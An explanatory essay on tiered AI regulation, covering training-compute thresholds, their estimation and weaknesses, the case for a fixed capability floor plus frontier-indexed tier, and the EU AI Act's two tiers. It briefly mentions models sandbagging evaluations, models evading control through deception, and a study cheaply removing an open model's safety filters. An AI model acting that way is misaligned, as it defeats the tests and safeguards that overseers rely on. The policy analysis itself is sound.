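# Tiered AI regulation with fixed capability floors and frontier-indexed top tiers

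## What thresholds and tiers do in AI law

Tiered AI regulation sorts AI models, or the companies that develop them, into classes called tiers and gives each tier its own legal duties. A threshold is the measured value above which a duty applies. A fixed floor is a threshold set at a level of dangerous capability, such as real help with building a biological weapon. It triggers duties permanently, even after the best models have far surpassed it. Other thresholds move with the frontier, meaning the most capable models or the largest training runs at a given time. A tier with such a threshold is frontier-indexed. For example, it might cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run. A hybrid scheme has both a fixed floor and a frontier-indexed tier.

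The best-known thresholds in AI law are based on the number of operations used to train a model. The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order had one at 10^26. Much of the argument over tiers arises because the amount of computation used in training does not measure how dangerous a model is.

### Why draw a line at all

A government could skip thresholds, test every new model for dangerous capabilities, and regulate those that have them. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised that possibility in 2024 when he asked whether regulators should look at a system's actual risks, regardless of what it cost to build. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an essay written shortly afterwards, objects that such tests are slow and expensive. Applying them to every model would require thousands of evaluations of models that foreseeably pose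 no such risks, and the cost would burden startups most. The essay proposes using a cheap filter to pick out the models worth testing, then basing restrictions on the test results.

Tests can also be inconclusive or misleading. Heim and Koessler (2024) note in *Training Compute Thresholds* that evaluators struggle to prove that a model lacks a capability, that small changes in a prompt can change the result, and that a developer can choose flattering tests. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

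Evaluations can also come too late, because they require a model to test and some precautions make sense earlier, such as protecting a model from theft while its developer is still training it. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, experts expect the most advanced models to have capabilities that are hard to predict before development and may stay unknown for a while after it. A regulator who wants to act early therefore needs a cruder sign of danger.

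Other fields use crude indicators in the same way. Heim and Koessler cite the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks they create. The regulator uses the user count to decide which platforms to examine, not as proof that they cause harm.

### Training compute and how to estimate it

AI laws usually set thresholds by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI training, can perform up to 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, a single A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a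 week and need roughly a thousand years to reach 10^25. Because the numbers are so large, people write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, each a factor of ten.

Anyone who knows two facts about a model can estimate its training compute. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, explain the arithmetic. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter. Working backwards to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Hence:

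training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the European Commission's example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, which is less than a hundredth of the EU's 10^25 threshold. The formula also works well for large models. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10^25 from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed count, a difference of about 6%.

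A second method estimates training compute from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips by their top speed, the training time, and the share of top speed they achieve in practice, typically 20 to 60%. Meta used 16,384 chips for Llama 3.1, each capable of nearly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of top speed, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which fits the two to four months that Erben and colleagues give as normal for a large run. Across 23 models with enough published detail for both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable when the thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

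Deciding which operations to count is harder. Most go into pre-training, the main run in which a model learns from a large body of text. Developers then improve the model by fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, and by other post-training methods. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, since fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% and many companies repeat it on the same model. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the compute used to generate artificial training data. The choice mattered little when Heim and Koessler wrote, but within a year the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training.

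### Why compute became the usual trigger

Training compute has a combination of practical advantages that no other measure offers. Large training runs are expensive, so developers plan them carefully and know roughly how much compute they will use before they start. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing the model's design or data. Using less compute to stay under a threshold also produces a weaker model, while a developer can game a benchmark without weakening the model.

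Training runs that use more compute also cost more. On Heim and Koessler's 2024 assumptions, the computing cost of a final training run was about $7 million at 10^25 operations and $70 million at 10^26. A high threshold therefore leaves out universities and small firms without a separate exemption, at least until computing gets cheaper.

The link between compute and danger is weaker and runs through several steps. Researchers have found that a model's error in predicting text falls at a fairly steady rate as training compute rises, a pattern described by scaling laws. Lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Heim and Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, stress that none of these correlations is perfect and call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Erben and colleagues add that compute gives some guide to average performance over many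 tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any one of them. This is a problem for lawmakers, who often worry about one particular task, such as designing a pathogen.

The first compute threshold in force came with President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. The order defined the models it covered in two ways. The main definition described dangerous capabilities: substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A company could not easily tell in advance whether its next model would fit that description, so the order also set a temporary threshold until the Department of Commerce wrote its own technical criteria. This threshold covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.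 Companies with models above the threshold had to notify the government of their plans, describe how they protected the model from theft, and share their safety test results.

The order's general threshold of 10^26 operations was above any model then on the market and was meant to catch the next generation. As late as July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model whose developer had officially reported crossing it, although by one estimate a biological model had passed the lower threshold. Hyperdimensional's sceptical essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* says the aim was to get OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta to talk to the federal government about their plans, and accepts that a compute threshold was good enough for that. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

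### What a compute count misses

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. It improves as researchers find better model designs, training methods and data, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler distinguish this from evasion, since no developer can just decide to be more efficient. The distinction is fair but doesn't help a regulator, because a model below the threshold is just as dangerous either way. Changing the threshold is not an easy fix, because lowering it to keep pace would cover more and more small developers, while raising it to spare them would let more capable models through.

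Distillation is a more deliberate route to a small, strong model. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", which keeps most of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the compute. In *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the lawyer Harned describes how a company might exploit this in Europe by training a teacher above 10^25 operations, never offering it there, and selling only a student that falls below the threshold. Whether this works depends largely on whether the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that, under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the original model's compute also counts when regulators judge whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model. Erben and colleagues would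 count only the operations the teacher performs while teaching, not those used to train it, so a small student of a very large teacher would still count as a small model.

The third omission is inference compute, the operations a model performs when it answers. A model that reasons at length, or tries a problem many times and keeps the best attempt, can do things it could not do in one quick pass. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, as an unmeasured illustration, that a capability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 in one that works longer on each answer. A gap of that size would put the second model far below both the European and American thresholds. Ansari also compares the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code, and finds no duty in any of them that depends on inference compute.

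*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) recommends including inference in any measure of what a model can do. But much inference happens after release, in amounts that vary with the user and the question. If regulators waited to count it before applying a threshold, they would lose the main advantage of using compute, which is that developers know the figure early.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, made the best-known case against compute thresholds, concluding that hard-coded ones are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had overlooked the thresholds' purpose, which is to select models for closer examination. They also expected the link between training compute and capability to loosen only gradually, but it loosened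 faster. The 2025 study that Heim co-wrote with Erben states that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened, and that its recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier. This carries more weight because Heim had defended the thresholds. The study still rates training compute as the best proxy available before a model's release.

### Three choices that often get confused

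People who argue about "compute thresholds" are often arguing about different things. A lawmaker has to decide separately what to measure, what duty should apply once the threshold is crossed, and whether the threshold should change over time.

Thresholds can also use measures other than compute. Tested capability is closer to the risk, but it comes later and takes more work to establish. Training cost is easy to audit, as is company revenue, which can be used in rules aimed at developers instead of models. Lawmakers can also combine measures, and the choice between "and" and "or" can change a law's scope. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* traces this through SB 1047, the California bill that borrowed the 10^26 figure and that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered a model if it exceeded 10^26 operations *or* could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model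 of that size, so it would have included efficient models below the compute threshold. In the final version, a newly trained model had to exceed 10^26 operations *and* cost more than $100 million to train, so more large models would have fallen outside the bill as computing got cheaper.

The less accurate a measure is, the lighter the duties it triggers should be. Under Heim and Koessler's rule of thumb, a crude proxy should trigger only cheap and reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator or running tests, while costly restrictions should wait for better evidence. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise rejects compute as a basis for deciding whether a risky activity may go ahead. A crude line can be softened by making it a rebuttable presumption, a legal assumption that stands unless the developer proves otherwise, as the EU does with its 10^25 line. Distinguishing between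 light and costly duties resolves some of the apparent disagreement over compute thresholds. The Hyperdimensional essay, for example, tolerates a compute threshold for starting conversations but rejects one for any rule that imposes real costs on developers.

Thresholds also differ in how they change over time. A law can set a number and let officials revise it, as the American order and the EU AI Act did, or it can set a formula. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run at any given time. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. Training compute at the frontier grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, the threshold would reach at least 2 × 10^26 a year later, and a model trained with 10^26 operations would drop out of the tier despite being no safer.

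*The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer by the AI developer Cohere that draws on Hooker's essay, suggests dynamic thresholds as one remedy for the weaknesses of static ones. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could not be sure which rules a planned model would face, and that leading laboratories might time their disclosures to shift the threshold. A threshold tied to the largest training run would also miss models that reach the same capability with less compute.

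The direction a compute threshold should move depends on its purpose. If a regulator wants early warning of what the next models can do, the threshold should rise with the frontier, so that attention stays on the few new models. If the regulator wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous capability, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. A constant compute threshold serves neither purpose for long, and it is not a fixed capability floor, because the capability that a given amount of compute can produce changes every year.

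## The case for pairing a fixed floor with a moving top tier

The argument for a hybrid is that AI law has to deal with two kinds of danger, and a single threshold can track only one of them. As the technology improves, known hazards spread to cheaper models and unknown hazards appear in ever larger ones. The law therefore needs a fixed capability floor to cover the known hazards and a top tier that moves with the frontier to cover the unknown ones.

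### Known hazards and unknown ones

Suppose that this year's best model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that three years later the best models can do far more. The old model's instructions will still work, and the pathogen will be just as deadly. The danger comes from what the model can do, so a duty meant to contain that danger should not lapse when newer models surpass the old one.

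Better models could in principle remove the threat from weaker ones by helping defenders. This is plausible in computer security, where a stronger model might find and fix a software flaw before anyone uses a weaker one to exploit it. Defence may be harder in biology. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that even a very capable protein-predicting model may not easily find cures for toxic agents that a somewhat weaker model helped to develop. People disagree about how many old hazards defences will eventually make harmless, but the case for a fixed floor holds even if only a few stay dangerous.

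Regulators can't write a floor for a hazard that nobody has found, and people can be slow to discover what a model can do. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-3. Researchers had wide access to it for nine months before they discovered how much its answers improved when they asked it to think step by step, and a dangerous ability could go unnoticed for as long.

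Surprises of this kind are most likely in models that go beyond anything people have tested. A model well behind the frontier resembles others that many people have already used and tested. Heim and Koessler rank models above the current frontier as the most important for a compute threshold to cover, because their dangerous capabilities may be unprecedented and hard to predict. A model's novelty depends on its rank, so it fades as newer models overtake it.

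Toner and Fist wrote *Regulating the AI Frontier* after a series of workshops in 2023 run by two Washington research groups, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). They found that some people used "frontier AI" for models at or beyond the cutting edge, which matches a moving top tier, and others for any model above a certain level of riskiness, which matches a fixed floor. They note that a definition based on riskiness would in time cover models far behind the state of the art. That is odd for a definition of "frontier", but it is what a hazard floor is supposed to do. They concluded that governments probably need to manage both kinds of risk, though perhaps not within a single regulatory structure.

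Kumar and Manning (2025) approach the same question from the perspective of enforcement in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, which forecasts how many models various thresholds will cover. In their view, the choice between an absolute and a relative threshold depends partly on whether risk comes from the amount of compute used to train a model or from that amount relative to the frontier. Supporters of a hybrid answer that some risks depend on the absolute amount and others on the relative amount.

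### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues offer the clearest account of why the two dangers separate. They follow a developer's money through two conversions. Spending buys a number of operations, at a rate that depends on hardware prices. The operations then produce a certain level of performance, at a rate that depends on algorithmic efficiency. In symbols:

performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

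Here f_h is the price performance of hardware and f_a is algorithmic efficiency, both of which improve over time. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Falling costs have two consequences. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance, so the developers who spend the most reach levels no one has reached before. The same improvement produces both effects, so a better training method that lets a start-up match last year's best model also lets the leading laboratory surpass it.

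Pilz and colleagues imagine three groups: large investors who push the frontier, secondary firms with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with small ones. A hypothetical Capability X requires a level of performance that nobody can reach at first. The large investors reach it after one round of improvements and the secondary firms after another. Eventually an individual can afford to train a model with Capability X. By then the large investors are well past that level and may have discovered a dangerous Capability Y. A regulator would then have to deal with a widely available X and a new Y in the same year.

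The model is conceptual, and the slopes of its curves are not meant as empirical estimates. In its basic form, it assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from better methods, and that people can use only the models they train themselves. Relaxing these assumptions can lengthen or shorten the delay before others catch up. Leading laboratories have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead. But publishing a model's weights removes the delay, because others then get its capabilities without training anything.

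If performance hit a ceiling, the leaders would stop advancing while everyone else caught up, and a top tier based on distance from the frontier would no longer pick out a few unusual models. Pilz and colleagues also note exceptions to the rule that large investors encounter dangers first. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein predictor, took only about 10^20 operations to train, roughly three orders of magnitude fewer than GPT-3. A specialised biological model could therefore be dangerous without coming near a top tier based on compute.

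### How soon a moving tier loses a known hazard

A short calculation shows how fast the two movements pull a law apart. Suppose that a hazard first appears in the largest training run of the day, at 10^26 FLOP. Each year, better algorithms divide the compute that the hazard needs by a factor *a*, and the largest run grows by a factor *f*. After *t* years:

compute the hazard needs = 10^26 / a^t

Suppose also that the law has only a frontier-indexed tier, which starts one order of magnitude below the largest run:

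start of the top tier = 10^25 × f^t

On the first day the tier has room to spare, since it reaches down to a tenth of the compute that the hazard needs. The room shrinks from both ends. The tier stops catching the cheapest dangerous model once 10^25 × f^t is greater than 10^26 / a^t, which simplifies to:

(a × f)^t > 10

With illustrative values of *a* = 3 and *f* = 5, the product is 15, and 15^t reaches 10 when *t* is about 0.85 years, or roughly 10 months. The value of *f* is at the top of the recent range for frontier training runs. The value of *a* is a little faster than the rate CNAS (2024) gave for large language models, a doubling of efficiency every eight to nine months. *a* covers only algorithmic efficiency because cheaper chips let more developers afford a given number of operations but don't change how many the hazard requires.

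| Years after the hazard appears | Compute the hazard needs (FLOP) | Start of the top tier (FLOP) | Coverage gap (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 | none |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.0 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 3.7 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^27 |

After two years, the gap spans a factor of more than 20. It includes 10^26, the amount of compute used to train the model that first showed the hazard, so a developer could repeat that training run and face no duties. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, the compute for the cheapest dangerous model would cost about $8 million.

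Either trend alone would open the gap. If algorithms stopped improving, the growth of the largest run would carry the tier past 10^26 after about 17 months. If the largest run stopped growing, algorithmic progress would open a gap after about 25 months. Starting the tier lower only delays the gap. Each extra order of magnitude adds another 10 months of delay and brings in many more models that pose no new danger.

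The calculation assumes that compute alone determines whether a model is hazardous. But a developer with poor data might use 10^26 operations and produce a harmless model, while one that distils a larger model might produce a hazardous one with far fewer operations than the formula implies. The gap is a range in which dangerous models can fall outside the law, though many models in that range will be harmless. Different values of *a* and *f* would change the dates, but a gap eventually opens as long as their product is greater than one.

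### Why a constant compute figure is not a hazard floor

In this example, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability floor falls over time. A constant threshold of 10^26 FLOP would start to miss dangerous models as soon as algorithms improved, and after a year it would miss those trained with between a third of that amount and the full amount. A constant threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not start to miss dangerous models for about 25 months.

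Lawmakers have nonetheless set fixed compute thresholds. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses a similar figure. Such a threshold neither marks a constant level of danger nor follows the frontier, though it may look like a permanent standard because the number stays the same.

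The obvious remedy is to define the floor by capability instead of operations. A regulator must then find the models that have the capability, and the access effect adds more candidates every year. Pistillo and colleagues count two models above 10^23 FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by 2024. Carefully testing all of them for biological and cyber hazards would create the slow, expensive regime that compute thresholds were meant to avoid. This is a serious objection to any hazard floor, and supporters of a hybrid can only partly answer it.

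One proposal is to separate the capability floor from the filter that selects models for testing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. A hybrid can use both by basing the duty on capability and using a compute threshold that falls over time to determine which developers must run the test.

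*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a white paper that Anderljung and Korinek wrote with 22 others before their article of the same name, suggests that a formula could lower that line as new models score better on standard benchmarks for the same compute, much as American laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A related idea is to set the line in "effective compute", which counts operations at the efficiency of a chosen year. Pistillo and colleagues cite a proposal for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of "2022-level effective compute". A model trained in 2024 with half as many operations would cross that line if algorithms had become more than twice as efficient since 2022. There is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and Heim and Koessler explain that the result depends on the measure of performance used. Error in predicting text is easy to measure but is a poor guide to whether a model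 could help with weapons, while tests of dangerous capabilities have the difficulties that the filter was supposed to avoid.

Regulators could also exempt weaker models from the pool. If testers have shown that one model lacks a dangerous capability, then models expected to perform worse probably lack it too. The white paper raises this option, but its main weakness is that a model that looks inferior on paper may have a better algorithm or better data. Toner and Fist mention a different approach, in which the law starts with broad coverage and lets companies exempt themselves by demonstrating that they behave responsibly. American copyright law treats online platforms this way.

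The top tier also makes screening smaller models easier. Frontier developers will encounter each hazard first, so someone should already have a test for it by the time it reaches smaller models. Running an established test on a small model takes less work than searching a new model for dangers nobody has described.

The cost of reaching a fixed floor will still fall, eventually bringing it within reach of universities and small firms, and after that perhaps individuals. *Frontier AI Regulation* accepts that if millions of people could build such models, regulators might do better to concentrate on how people use them and on protection against dangerous uses. Pilz and colleagues suggest controls on laboratory equipment and checks on orders for synthetic DNA. For any one hazard, then, a floor on developers works best while few can afford to reach it, though the danger continues after that.

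### What each tier would require

At the floor, the regulator knows the hazard and can require safeguards against it. Anderljung and Korinek suggest, for example, that developers may need to let only vetted researchers use systems that can identify novel pathogens. They also urge great restraint in publishing the weights of frontier models, citing a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's open models with less than $200 of technical resources. Floor duties would therefore include security against theft, limits on access and conditions on release, all in proportion to the hazard.

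*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* supports the fixed floor, arguing that capability thresholds can serve as a key trigger for additional safety measures. Some companies already do this voluntarily. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework in which certain capabilities trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A legal floor would extend the practice to developers that haven't adopted it, including those well behind the frontier.

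In the top tier the regulator doesn't yet know what to guard against, so developers' main duties are to look for dangers and to report. Toner and Fist describe a register of frontier models, in which developers would record training compute, key facts about data and design, the results of dangerous-capability tests, and their security practices. They judged in 2023 that governments could start the register immediately, but that mandatory tests were premature because experts had not agreed on a suitable set. Anderljung and Korinek would go further, requiring developers to spend significant resources looking for dangers and independent experts to probe the results. For the riskiest systems, a company would have to present a safety case, which is an evidence-based argument that the system's risks are acceptable.

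Top-tier duties can also include precautions. Heim and Koessler would allow a compute threshold to trigger security measures during testing, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Decisions about lasting safeguards would come after the test results.

The tiers also depend on each other. Anderljung and Korinek observe that under the 2023 American executive order, the government might have learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model but lacked clear authority to stop it. A floor would supply binding rules for such a case. The floor, in turn, would soon be out of date without the top tier, because developers discover new hazards there. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests that an expert regulator could keep a list of dangerous capabilities and add to it. The white paper also warns of "regulatory creep", in which officials define danger more and more broadly,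 and proposes that legislators limit this by naming the factors officials must consider, such as the scale and probability of harm.

Pilz and colleagues argue that society's chance to prepare for a dangerous capability comes after its discovery and before its spread to malicious or irresponsible people. In the worked example, the regulator has about 10 months to add a new hazard to the floor before the first dangerous models fall below the top tier. When a model leaves the top tier, its developer could stop the open-ended search for new dangers but would keep any floor duties. The GPT-3 example suggests that the developer should also keep some duty to report later discoveries.

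Companies might respond to a relative line by staying just below it. Toner and Fist compare this to the American rule that financial institutions must report transactions above $10,000, which has led many people to split large payments into smaller ones. An AI developer could split or relabel its training runs, or wait for the line to rise. If the line moves every three months, as in an example by Kumar and Manning, and the largest run grows fivefold a year, the line rises by about 50% each quarter. A model slightly too large for an exemption in March might qualify in June.

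This manoeuvre gains the company less in a hybrid than under a single moving line. Any known hazard still triggers the floor duties, whatever the model's size. The company escapes only the search for unknown hazards, and only if it trains with less than a tenth of the compute of the largest run, which normally means building a weaker model. A company with much better algorithms than its rivals is an exception, because it could build a model with unprecedented capabilities below the line. With algorithmic efficiency improving threefold a year, a lead of about two years would make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

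A trigger based on the whole company would partly solve this problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests one based on a developer's total annual spending on AI research or compute, so that developers couldn't avoid it by splitting a training run. It would still miss an efficient newcomer with a small budget. Cloud companies could help detect evasion. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that they monitor compute use continuously and begin identity and risk checks when customers approach a threshold. Open-weight models need a separate rule, because one developer can publish a model just below the line and another can train it further. *Frontier AI Regulation* suggests minimal requirements for the open release of models one or two orders of magnitude below the threshold.

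### Who argues for the full pairing

Most of this literature supplies parts of the hybrid. In a 2023 comment letter to the US Treasury, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, Sarah Bauerle Danzman and colleagues come closest to the full pairing. They expect thresholds for models in areas such as biosecurity and cybersecurity to be "more static, and capture an absolute level of risk", but call thresholds for frontier models more generally "a constantly moving target". They were writing about American investment in foreign technology, so they did not work out safety duties for developers.

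Toner and Fist say both halves are needed but recommend starting with the moving one, which they consider more feasible. *Frontier AI Regulation* presents the halves as alternatives. Its main definition covers models that could have dangerous capabilities, while some of its authors would prefer to define frontier development by its pursuit of novel and broad capabilities. Heim and Koessler propose a compute filter followed by capability tests. Pilz and colleagues explain why the dangers diverge but do not propose a tier scheme. Kumar and Manning show how a relative threshold would work and leave open whether it is better than an absolute one.

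Others want only a moving tier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a threshold of 10^26 FLOP that should rise over time so that it affects only a small number of frontier systems. The Transformer essay proposes testing every model above the line and raising the line if the tests find nothing dangerous. That rule makes sense while the tests find nothing. Once they find a hazard, either the line has to stop rising or another rule has to keep covering models with that hazard. The essay's rule does not cover what happens when cheaper models acquire the same capability.

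## The EU AI Act's two tiers for general-purpose models

The EU AI Act divides general-purpose AI models into two tiers. A company that offers any such model in the EU must document it and have a copyright policy. If the model carries "systemic risk", the company must also test it for dangers and reduce them. This structure resembles the hybrid described above, with broad duties at the bottom and a few advanced models at the top, but its lower tier has little to do with dangerous capabilities. The Act defines its top tier by comparison with the best models of the day, yet identifies those models using a numerical threshold that hasn't changed since the law passed.

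### Which models are general-purpose

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The definition has no numerical threshold, so companies had no simple way to check whether it covered their models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body and the only enforcer of these rules, supplied a test in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images from text or video from text.

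The figure builds on a recital (an explanatory paragraph before the articles of an EU law) that mentions models with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data. By the formula given earlier, a one-billion-parameter model reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. Orrick's *Guidelines on the scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that the Commission first proposed 10^22. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that the Act should not cover models like the smaller ones among its examples, which academics and non-profit groups had trained purely for research.

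The test is only indicative. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 FLOP, and an unusually versatile model counts as general-purpose even below 10^23. The guidelines don't bind companies, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The lower tier is broad, since the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at the 10^23 level when the guidelines appeared, according to The Stack.

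### Two routes into the upper tier

Article 51 places a general-purpose model in the upper tier if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models".

The definition in Article 3(64) is purely relative: a model meets it by matching the most advanced models, whatever they can do. It doesn't mention weapons, cyberattacks or any particular level of skill. In its guidelines, the European Commission expects the required level to change as capabilities increase, and "does not consider it to refer to a fixed level of capabilities". In a separate Q&A, the Commission attributes systemic risk to the most advanced models "at any given point in time" or to others with an equivalent impact. Maldonado,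 in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, cites Article 3(64) as an example of a moving definition already in law and urges the US Congress to commission one of its own.

A company can't easily tell whether its model will match the world's best, especially before training it. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Under the guidelines, this total includes all compute the company uses on the model from the start of the main training run onward. A company that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP at first and 3 × 10^24 FLOP in later training would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

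Article 52 gives the company two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition or the company learns that it will. The Commission wants companies to estimate total training compute before they start a large run. The notice must give the estimate to two significant digits and explain how the company calculated it. Erben and colleagues estimate that developers typically become sure of crossing the threshold one to three weeks before the main run begins, so the Commission may be notified before there is a model to test.

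The 10^25 FLOP threshold is only a presumption, but it also determines when developers must notify the Commission. According to the guidelines, crossing it is the only event that triggers this duty for a company training its own model, unless the Commission adopts further criteria. If an efficient developer matched the frontier with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its model would meet the definition in Article 3(64) and belong in the upper tier from that moment, but the Commission would have to find this out itself.

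*A Proposal to Identify High Impact Capabilities of General-Purpose AI Models*, an external study for the Commission's research service, describes a more direct measure. It would combine a model's scores on several general benchmarks into a single capability score and compare that with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. This would implement Article 3(64) fairly faithfully, but it would rank models by general ability rather than test them for particular hazards.

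The second route, designation, has no minimum amount of compute. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Act's list of criteria, reproduced in Prighter's *Annex XIII*, begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* describes another study for the research service, which proposes treating the number of people who use a model as a key sign of systemic risk. By that measure, a popular model well behind the frontier might qualify.

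A company's duties for a designated model begin when the Commission informs it of the designation. After six months, the company can ask for a reassessment if it has new reasons.

### The duties of each tier

The duties in the table come from Articles 53 and 55, along with the notification duty in Article 52. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a similar list.

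| Duty | Every general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | Yes, with an open-source exemption | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | Yes |
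| Evaluate the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | Yes |
| Protect the model and its infrastructure from cyberattack | No | Yes |

A company with an upper-tier model must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, from development through release and use. It must also meet the documentation duties even if it releases the model under an open-source licence, which would exempt a lower-tier model.

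The Act leaves much of the detail to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. IDPC's *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, describes the Code as a voluntary tool that independent experts prepared to help companies comply. Under *Article 55*, an upper-tier company that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

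The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the upper tier. As Maldonado notes, the Code narrows systemic risk to four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the chapter must set risk tiers for each area, defined mainly by measurable model capabilities, and include at least one tier that its model hasn't reached. The lowest biological tier, for instance, might describe a model that can explain published methods, and the next a model that can correct a novice's mistakes in the laboratory. The company then uses the tiers to judge whether the model's risk is acceptable given the safeguards in place.

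The chapter also lets a company treat a new model as similarly safe to one whose risks it has already found acceptable, and skip some of the work, including evaluation by outside experts. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on the relevant tests and have no other differences likely to make it more dangerous. *Frontier AI Regulation* raised a similar exemption for weaker models, and both have the same weakness, which is that the tests may miss a danger.

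These risk tiers are the closest thing to a fixed capability floor in the EU's rules for general-purpose models. However, each company writes its own risk tiers and has to apply them only to models already in the Act's upper tier.

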